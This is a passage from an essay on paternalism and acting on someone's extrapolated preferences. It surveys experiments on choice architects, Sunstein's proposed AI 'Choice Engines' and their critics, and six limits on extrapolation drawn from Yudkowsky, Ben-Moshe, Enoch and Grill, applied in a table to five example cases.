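| Only his welfare, judged by his informed preference | Yes | Yes | 35.4% |
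| His welfare, judged by his informed preference, but without restricting his choice | Yes | No | 34.4% |
| Only his welfare, judged by some other standard | No | No | 17.5% |
| His freedom to choose, even though the spectator thinks the gamble is better for him | Yes | No | 12.7% |

Each spectator made only one of the three decisions, so the shares are estimated by subtracting one group's result from another's. For example, 69.8 percent of spectators gave the worker the $4 when they had to pick for him, but only 35.4 percent did so when they could have left the choice to him. The difference, 34.4 percentage points, is the estimated share of people who accept his informed preference as the standard but will not impose it. If spectators chose the gamble out of respect for the worker's actual choice, the estimates count them as judging his welfare by some other standard.

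The preference for gentler methods extends beyond the United States. In *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues ran a survey experiment with about 60,000 people in 58 countries. Overall, people preferred soft to hard paternalism, but the gap varied widely. It was larger where people had more economic security and where countries had more democratic capital.

### Acting on what someone would choose if informed

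*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people will act on an extrapolated preference. In its experiments, a chooser picks between a guaranteed sum and a lottery, and a choice architect can either let him choose or impose one of the two. The architect always knows the lottery's odds, but the chooser may not know them.

In an experiment with 300 architects, Grossmann varied how many sample draws from the lottery the chooser would see before deciding. The more draws the chooser saw, the fewer architects intervened. In a second experiment, with 600 architects, 22 percent intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8 percent when he knew them exactly. People therefore tend to defer to informed choices, as Sunstein's presumption recommends.

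Grossmann then described a chooser who did not know the odds, and told the architects which option the chooser would pick if he knew them. This extrapolation changes only one belief, and the architects had no reason to doubt it. They used the information, but their own preferences influenced what they imposed about as much. They also favored the safe option for its own sake. Architects imposed the certain sum in 79.6 percent of cases when both they and the informed chooser preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2 percent of cases when both preferred the lottery. Grossmann suggests that people may find it less controversial to impose an option that leaves no room for regret.

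He describes the architect's decision with a simple formula:

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z)

Here *z* is one of the two options. U(z) is 1 if the architect prefers *z* and 0 if she doesn't, and V(z) is 1 if *z* is the chooser's true preference and 0 if it isn't. The architect gives her own preference a weight of φ, which is between 0 and 1. An architect who only corrected means would have a φ of 0. If their preferences differ, her preferred option scores φ and his scores 1 − φ, so she sides with him whenever φ is below one half. In this model, she then has no reason to override him if he makes no mistakes.

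The formula also explains why an architect might leave someone's mistake uncorrected. Suppose φ is 0.6, and the architect prefers the certain sum. The chooser would want the lottery if he knew the odds, but he doesn't know them and is about to take the certain sum. By the architect's scoring, the certain sum is worth 0.6 and the lottery 0.4. If she tells him the odds, he will switch to the lottery, so she does better by saying nothing.

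The experiment gave some support to this prediction. Most architects wanted choosers to be informed, but architects were more likely to withhold information if they believed the chooser's mistakes would lead him toward the option they themselves preferred. Those who withheld it were also more likely to intervene, and about 3 percent of participants seemed to withhold it to give themselves an excuse for intervening.

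Grossmann says that health officials never correct people who overestimate the dangers of smoking, and he explains this with the same reasoning. This suggests a test of real policies. An official who cares only about means should be as ready to correct a mistake that keeps someone from smoking as one that leads him to smoke. If she corrects only mistakes that lead people to smoke, she may be promoting health as an end of her own. She might have other reasons, such as a limited budget or the harm from secondhand smoke, but then she should not claim to be only helping people act on their own preferences.

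### How a Choice Engine would work

An AI system might avoid some of these failings, because it could learn about a particular person instead of assuming that she resembles its designer. This is part of the appeal of Sunstein's Choice Engines. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay criticizing his paper *Liberal AI*, gives the example of someone who eats sensibly all day and loses control at ten in the evening. Calorie labels won't help her much, because they mostly influence people who already eat well. A Choice Engine could help her in four steps:

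1. It learns about her from evidence such as her past choices, her medical history, her recurring mistakes and what she tends to regret.
2. It estimates what she would choose if she were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases".
3. It recommends that choice, or rearranges the menu to make it more likely. It leaves her alone during the day, when she doesn't need help.
4. She accepts the recommendation or picks something else, since every option remains available.

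The second step is an extrapolation. Sunstein argues for trusting it on the ground that AI weakens Mill's argument from knowledge, since AI may come to know more than the person does about what information she lacks, how she is biased and what she will want next year.

According to Cosmos Institute, Sunstein's main safeguard is that people can always opt out. He also warns about manipulation, self-interested designers and biases in the AI itself, and he calls for regulation. He distinguishes liberal Choice Engines, which serve the chooser, from illiberal ones.

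These safeguards address the motives of the people who run the system and the freedom of the people who use it, but not how the system would distinguish a mistake from an end. Suppose the system predicts with near certainty that the woman will order a pizza at ten and regret it at eleven. Both predictions can be right, but the system can't determine from them whether her appetite or her regret better represents what she wants. It would need more information, such as whether she also regrets the evenings when she goes to bed hungry. Even a system that could predict all her behavior would need a rule for which parts to treat as errors.

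### Who decides what counts as a bias

When a Choice Engine corrects for bias, someone has to decide whether a late-night pizza is a failure of self-control or a legitimate preference for present pleasure. The main objection in the Cosmos Institute essay is that the system itself inevitably makes this decision, and so sets the standard by which it judges the person's choices. Following its advice feels to the person like progress toward their own true wishes, but the system has constructed its account of those wishes.

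In the laboratory, the architects in Cologne treated impatience as a fault even when no option was immediate, and held other people to their own standards of patience. If designers with similar views decide which choices count as biased, they could build their own ideals into the system's estimate of an unbiased person. Even with detailed knowledge of each user, the system would then steer all of them toward the kind of life its designers admire.

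But the system doesn't always have to set the standard. We can identify some errors without relying on anyone's view of a good life. A man who thinks a loan costs 5 percent when it costs 25 percent is wrong, and an adviser can correct him without deciding how much he should borrow. People can also say which of their habits they regard as problems. The woman in the example might ask for help in the evenings, or she might say that her late meals are the best part of her day and that she wants no advice about them. A Choice Engine that followed her answer would be applying her standard.

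Sunstein could add that people are also influenced when they choose without a Choice Engine. He pointed out in 2013 that options are always presented in some way, and that the presentation influences people whether they are in a cafeteria, buying insurance or visiting a website. Some sellers deliberately exploit human error, and competition can punish those who don't. Credit cards, mortgages and cell phone contracts give many examples. If the alternative to a Choice Engine is a lender who hides his fees, the engine may bring the borrower closer to her own ends.

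This is probably his best reply, and it is strong for loans and insurance, where buyers mostly agree about what they want and sellers profit from confusing them. It is less convincing for diet, careers or family life, where the woman may have no settled view for the system to follow, and its recommendations will partly shape what she wants. A seller also usually influences only one kind of purchase, and other sellers encourage her to choose differently. A single Choice Engine that advised her on everything would rely on the same picture of her each time, so any mistake about her ends would affect all her decisions at once.

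### What years of deference might do

Cosmos Institute describes how the system could also change the ends it is supposed to serve. A woman starts with preferences of her own. She accepts some recommendations, they turn out well, and the experience shapes what she wants next. The better the system does, the more sense it makes to follow it, and the less she practices judging for herself. After many rounds, its recommendations match her preferences because each has shaped the other. At every stage she would say that the system had made her better off.

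If this happened, her approval would be poor evidence that the system had understood her, for the same reason that a happy parent's approval is poor evidence for the nudge that led him to adopt. High accuracy would be poor evidence too, because a system can predict someone's choices better either by learning more about her or by making her more predictable.

More fundamentally, the essay objects that Sunstein reads Mill too narrowly. Mill argued that people know their own circumstances best, but he also thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use. Sunstein remarks that "the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic, but the music is romantic", yet according to Cosmos Institute he answers only the epistemic argument. Someone who lets a Choice Engine pick her car may get a better one than she would have chosen, but she has not had to work out what she wants from a car. Over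 a decade of such decisions, she keeps her right to opt out but loses much of her ability to use it well. That would also leave her vulnerable to a system designed to exploit her.

Cosmos Institute cites three studies from 2025 as early evidence. High school students who used ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on exams they took without it. Experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI coding assistants but believed they were faster. People who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. Coding assistants have since improved so much that the slowdown is no longer a good guide to their effect on speed. The finding that programmers misjudged the effect matters more here, because people who can't tell whether a tool is helping will find it hard to decide when to stop using it.

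These studies measured skill and self-assessment, not whether people's ends had changed, and a student can become worse at algebra while still caring about the same things. The claim that deference reshapes ends is a plausible prediction with little direct evidence so far. Researchers could test it by asking people about their priorities before they start using such a system and again a year later, and comparing them with similar people who had not used it. If only the users' priorities had moved toward what the system tended to recommend, that would be evidence of the drift the essay describes.

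Sunstein anticipated part of this objection in 2013, when he listed the loss of learning among the possible drawbacks of paternalism. He replied that objections of this kind are plausible but too abstract, because they depend on facts that may not hold in a particular setting. That seems partly right. Few people would be worse off for never learning to compare energy tariffs, and they could spend the time they saved on decisions they care about more. But his reply doesn't help someone who hands over the decisions through which she would have worked out what she cares about. To protect her judgment, a system could ask for her view before giving its recommendation. Her answer would also give it better evidence of what she wanted before it influenced her.

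## Limits proposed on how far extrapolation may go

Extrapolation always moves some way from what a person wants now, and few of its defenders think a helper may act on an idealized self's wishes however strange that self has become. Writers have proposed six main limits. Some restrict how far the idealized self may differ from the current one, and others restrict what a helper may do about the idealized self's wishes.

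### Stopping where a friend would no longer agree

Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolated wish is from the person's actual decision, which he calls "ground zero". The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the wish, medium if they would agree only after extended education and argument, and long if the wish would be incomprehensible to them. It also depends on how firm each step of the extrapolation is. He calls this scale ad hoc and expected to replace it with something more elegant.

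He thinks a person helping a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only a short distance, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". The only exceptions mentioned are dangerous ones, such as parents with their children.

This stopping rule works badly when somebody is stubborn about a plain fact. Suppose a widower is about to send his savings to a woman he has met only online. His daughter shows him that the woman's photographs are of someone else. He hears her out but still believes in the woman. He is as wrong about her as Fred was about the diamond, yet under the rule his daughter must stop. She would be allowed to go much further if her father were easily persuaded by whoever spoke to him last.

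Yudkowsky did not apply the rule to a powerful AI, and he uses a story about a genie to explain why. Fred makes a dangerous wish, and the genie tries to warn him. Fred orders it to stop its "insolent backtalk" and obey, so it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. A friend who gives up arguing usually leaves Fred to make his own mistake, but the genie supplies the power that makes the mistake deadly. The two reasons for the rule also concern human failings, which a well-designed AI need not share.

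He also wants extrapolation to reveal moral errors that people can't yet see. He suspects that some practice we consider harmless will one day look as bad as slavery does now. An AI that extrapolated only as far as people readily agree might never discover which practice that is.

Still, he would not simply follow a long-distance wish. He says he could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition only if the reason for doing so were one people could understand.

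These arguments apply to an AI that is very powerful and very good at extrapolating. A shopping assistant that often misreads its users has the same weakness as a meddling friend, so the stopping rule suits it better than Yudkowsky's exception does.

### Letting distant selves warn but not direct

For wishes beyond short distance, Yudkowsky suggests that an idealized self should find it easier to forbid something than to demand it. Its demands should lose force much faster than its prohibitions as distance and unpredictability increase. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

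Yudkowsky requires less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of possible futures than to steer people into one. This asymmetry makes sense because a warning usually leaves more options open. If a distant self warns a young woman against one career, she can still choose among hundreds, but if it directs her into one, she loses all the others. "Don't become anything except a doctor" is therefore a direction, even though it is worded as a warning, because it leaves her only one option.

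The warning rule doesn't help when there are only two options, because forbidding one means requiring the other. Warnings can also accumulate. If the young woman might develop in many different ways, one possible self might regret law, another medicine and a third music. If each could veto the career it regretted, she might have no career left to choose.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky moves his rules on coherence (agreement among people's extrapolated wishes) and influence out of the core proposal. The core is only a starting procedure, meant to determine what procedure people would want in its place. He worries that if every large change needed very wide agreement, people could never get far from the programmers' first attempt. He therefore treats the rules as optional features of a pleasant future world, and would allow them in the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct improvements.

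He kept the idea, since one of his answers to common questions still mentions "long-distance vetoes". His reason for moving the rules concerns a whole species revising its institutions, so it doesn't count against using the asymmetry when one person helps another.

### Going only where deliberation could lead

Ben-Moshe asks how a person could come to accept the authority of his own idealized self. A hammer blow or a conversion that has nothing to do with reasons might cause him to accept it, but neither would respect his ability to think. Paternalism is easier to justify if he could come to accept that authority by deliberating from his current judgments. Ben-Moshe calls this kind of paternalism *epistemic internal paternalism*.

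The test requires only that the person *could* accept the standard. If he already accepted it, he would consent, and paternalism would be unnecessary. Mr. R., the paralyzed rider who asks to come off his ventilator, may, for example, be too preoccupied with his accident to think the matter through this week.

Ben-Moshe's test also restricts how the helper may behave. The intern who wants to keep Mr. R. alive relies on his ability to deliberate, so she must not undermine it. She might refuse his request for a while, but she could not keep him too heavily sedated to think. Her justification is also temporary. If he talks about his situation over an extended period and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe thinks his physicians should concede that this may be what he really values.

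Mr. R. might ask why he should object less to his ideal self's values than to a stranger's, and this limit is meant to address that complaint. If he could recognize the authority of his ideal self's values through his own reasoning, they are less foreign to him than values he could acquire only by ceasing to reason.

The test allows more extrapolation than the stopping rule, because a medium-distance wish can pass it if the extended education consists of reasons the person can assess. But when careful thought could lead to several different wishes, the test doesn't determine which to follow. The woman who came to care about animals after a year of reading philosophy might have come to care about wilderness instead, and either wish would pass the test.

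The test also does not by itself exclude outside standards. If good arguments could lead the Jehovah's Witness to give up his faith, the test would permit the physician to give him blood based on society's opinion of religion. Ben-Moshe therefore thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when it passes the test and also takes its standard from the person's own judgments.

### Requiring actual consent

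Both the stopping rule and the deliberation test rely on what a person would agree to. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) asks when such hypothetical consent can take the place of actual consent. He starts with two objections. One is that hypothetical consent isn't consent, just as water that would have been here in other circumstances doesn't quench anyone's thirst. The other is that it adds nothing to the justification for acting. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, and her wanting to live already seems reason enough to give her one.

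Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that the doctor needn't know the patient's reasons. The patient might be afraid of death, feel a duty to her family or want to finish a philosophy paper. Her consent would matter in the same way whatever her reason.

He thinks this reply works better for "if she were conscious" or "if she were informed" than for "if she were rational". Asking what she would accept if rational is close to asking what there is good reason to accept, in which case her consent may add nothing. So the more extrapolators improve someone's reasoning and character, the less the result resembles that person's consent.

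His answer to the first objection depends on why actual consent matters. It can protect *nonalienation* (living by your own deep commitments) or *sovereignty* (having the final say). He argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but never sovereignty.

Enoch illustrates nonalienation with two unconscious patients who would refuse a life-saving transfusion if they were awake. One is a woman who is a committed Christian Scientist, and the other is a man who is afraid of needles but wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but he is much less sure about the woman, since treating her would still be an assault on her self. The cases differ in how each patient regards the desire to refuse.

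When sovereignty is at stake, by contrast, Enoch thinks that what a person would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is involved, but once he has insisted, the decision is his. He thinks sovereignty matters most in consent to sex, and a great deal in politics too.

If sovereignty always prevailed, an actual refusal would override any extrapolated preference. This is hard to accept when the man who fears needles is awake and will die without the transfusion. Enoch isn't sure whether doctors may force the transfusion on him, but thinks doing so would be less bad than forcing one on the Christian Scientist.

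Relying on actual consent can also permit too much. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the premise that consent is extremely important but often suspicious. One reason is that people adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. For example, a wife who has never seen a woman manage her own money may sincerely agree that her husband should control hers.

A good extrapolation can show that a person wants to be asked. Enoch mentions an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. An extrapolator who predicted only the colleague's answer to "May I borrow this?" would miss that he cares about being asked.

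### Respecting choices and preferences together

In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Kalle Grill argues that we owe some respect to each of three expressions of a person's will: their choices, their actual preferences, and their "true" preferences. The true preferences are an informed and coherent subset that deserves extra weight.

Grill argues that even a mistaken choice deserves some respect. Suppose a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by accident. His colleague has good reason to intervene, but it would still be somewhat disrespectful to swap the wrap on his tray for a hummus one. Preferences also matter when the person who holds them has no choice to make. If you are lending a jacket to a friend who prefers fashionable jackets to practical ones, you have some reason to lend her a fashionable one, even for a hike.

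His account of true preferences is a deliberately modest form of extrapolation. He rejects full information because there are indefinitely many facts a person could learn, and learning them might produce preferences with little connection to the actual person. He proposes a filter instead:

1. Consider only the preferences that the helper's action would affect.
2. Ask whether all of them can be satisfied in the world as it really is. Oedipus prefers Jocasta to any other wife, and any other wife to his mother. He doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother, so he doesn't know that these preferences conflict.
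3. If they can't all be satisfied, remove as few and as weak preferences as possible. The strength of a preference is what the person would sacrifice for it.

The filter never adds a preference, such as a love of safety that the person didn't already have, but it can still justify stopping him. Grill imagines a man who crosses a dangerous bridge because he thinks it is the only way to save his family from ruin. In fact, he can't save them even by crossing. His actual preferences, weighed by strength, favor letting him cross. The filter removes his preference for saving his family because it is impossible to satisfy, and his wish to survive then favors holding him back.

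A preference based on a false belief can pass the filter if it happens to be satisfiable. James, who refuses a vaccine because he thinks it contains a microchip, can easily satisfy his wish to avoid the vaccine. If this wish conflicts with his wish to stay healthy, the stronger one survives, even if it is based entirely on the false belief.

Grill also doubts that there is a principled way to weigh choices, actual preferences and true preferences against each other. Two helpers could both follow his account and treat the same person in opposite ways.

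### Telling the person and leaving the act to them

A helper can avoid much of this by telling the person what the extrapolation shows and letting him decide whether to act on it. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, gives a reason to prefer this approach. He imagines keeping kosher but being tempted by bacon, which a cafeteria owner helps him resist by placing it away from eye level. He can still take the bacon, so he keeps his sovereignty, and he eats in accordance with his deep commitments. But something is missing, because the owner's arrangement explains much of his success.

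Enoch argues that full autonomy requires a person's life to follow their commitments *because* they chose that it should. He compares a life that matches them for some other reason to a skilled archer hitting the bullseye by luck. Someone who listens to an expert and then decides can meet this requirement, and so could someone who listens to a report about their idealized self. Someone who is secretly given what that self would choose does not meet it, because the result doesn't come from their own choice.

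Telling people things can also be a way of steering them, even when nothing said is false. In another of Enoch's examples, someone waits until after a good dinner to bring up vacations because his partner is more likely to give way then.

The genie is the hardest case for this limit because it warns Fred of the danger and then helps him go ahead. The limit is easier to defend if leaving the act to Fred doesn't oblige the helper to carry it out. A friend can explain why a plan is dangerous and decline to help, but a doctor often can't stay uninvolved in this way, because declining to disconnect a ventilator keeps the patient on it.

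Yudkowsky has a different worry, that people might one day find that asking their extrapolated volition is the only way they know to answer questions. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies. So if someone disagrees with humankind's extrapolated volition, he says, an AI acting on it should not argue with people or even display its reasoning.

The same could happen to one person. If she could look up what her idealized self thinks about every moral question, she might stop doing the thinking that the extrapolation was supposed to predict. But acting on her volition without telling her gives her no practice in moral thinking either. A better compromise is to share the facts and arguments without telling her what her idealized self concludes. The helper would tell Fred where the diamond is, without adding that a wiser Fred would choose box B.

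### The limits applied to five cases

Suppose a helper is confident that her extrapolation is correct, and wants to do one of the following:

- give Fred box B, which contains the diamond, although he asked for box A
- hide the papers for Fred's spiteful lawsuit against Steve
- keep Mr. R. on his ventilator
- take the coin flip on behalf of the cautious gambler, who chose a certain $45
- enroll Sunstein's Mary, who would be content with any default, in the Gold health plan because most informed people choose it

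The table shows whether each limit would let her.

| Limit | Fred's boxes | Fred and Steve | Mr. R. | The cautious gambler | Mary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop where the person would no longer readily agree | Yes | No, the calmer Fred is at medium distance | No, if he has heard the argument and still asks to die | Only if she would readily agree once she saw the average winnings | Yes, but it would allow Bronze too |
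| Let distant selves warn but not direct | Yes, the informed Fred is not distant | Yes, as a warning against one act | Unclear, since forbidding death means demanding life | No, she has no disaster to be warned about | No, she would regret neither plan |
| Go only where deliberation could lead | Yes | Only if he could reason his way out of suing | Yes, until he has had time to talk it through | Unsettled, she could reason her way to either option | Unsettled, for the same reason |
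| Require actual consent | Not if he insists on box A | Not unless he asked for such help | No | No | Not until she agrees |
| Respect choices and preferences together | Yes, at a small cost to his choice | Depends which he wants more, to sue or to be free of hatred | Depends on the strength of his conflicting wishes | No | Unsettled, she has no prior preference |
| Tell the person and leave the act to them | Tell him where the diamond is | Tell him that hatred is his motive | Discuss what he would miss, then respect his answer | Show her the average winnings | Explain the plans and ask her to choose |

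Several of Grill's entries need explaining. Fred's preference for box A conflicts with his stronger preference for the diamond, so the filter removes it.

Fred may resemble Oedipus in the lawsuit case. If he wants to sue Steve and also wants never to act from hatred, he can't have both, although he doesn't know it. Grill would follow whichever wish is stronger today, whereas Yudkowsky also considers how the wish to be free of hatred would grow.

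The gambler's choices violate expected utility theory, but she can have the certain $45 in one choice and the small chance of $100 in the other, so both preferences pass Grill's filter. His idea of coherence is weaker than economists' idea of consistency, and it gives no one a reason to correct her.

### Where the limits agree and conflict

All six limits permit telling Fred where the diamond is, and most also permit giving him box B if he hasn't insisted on box A. None clearly allows a helper to replace the gambler's caution with indifference to risk unless she would accept the change herself.

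The proposed limits give different answers about the lawsuit because Fred sincerely wishes to outgrow his hatred, but that wish is not a request for help. Under the warning rule, what Fred would want if he were calmer can block a single act, while the stopping rule and the consent requirement protect his present wish to sue. Telling him that he is acting from hatred might resolve the conflict between the rules, but it would remain if he went ahead anyway.

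With Mr. R., the consent requirement supports his refusal of treatment now, and the deliberation test supports it only after he has had time to think. If he persists, both eventually lead to disconnecting the ventilator. Disconnecting it too early can't be undone, but each week of delay forces him to live in a condition he has rejected. The intern could reduce the conflict by asking him to wait until a particular date, when the doctors would do as he asked. If he agreed, she would have his actual consent to the delay. If he declined, she would have to decide whether the chance that he would change his mind justified overruling him.

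Mary's case is different because the limits barely conflict. They restrict how far a helper may depart from what Mary wants, but she has no settled wish to depart from. Asking her to choose would at least leave the decision to her, although how someone presents the plans may still affect her answer.

The conflicts would not disappear if extrapolation became perfectly accurate. Better predictions would weaken the case for the stopping rule, which depends partly on people's poor record at predicting each other, but sovereignty doesn't depend on that record. Yudkowsky gives a person's immediate decision some weight, but would sometimes let the horror that a future self would predictably feel outweigh it. For Enoch, if the decision belongs to the person and he has actually made it, even a perfect prediction of that horror could not count as his consent.
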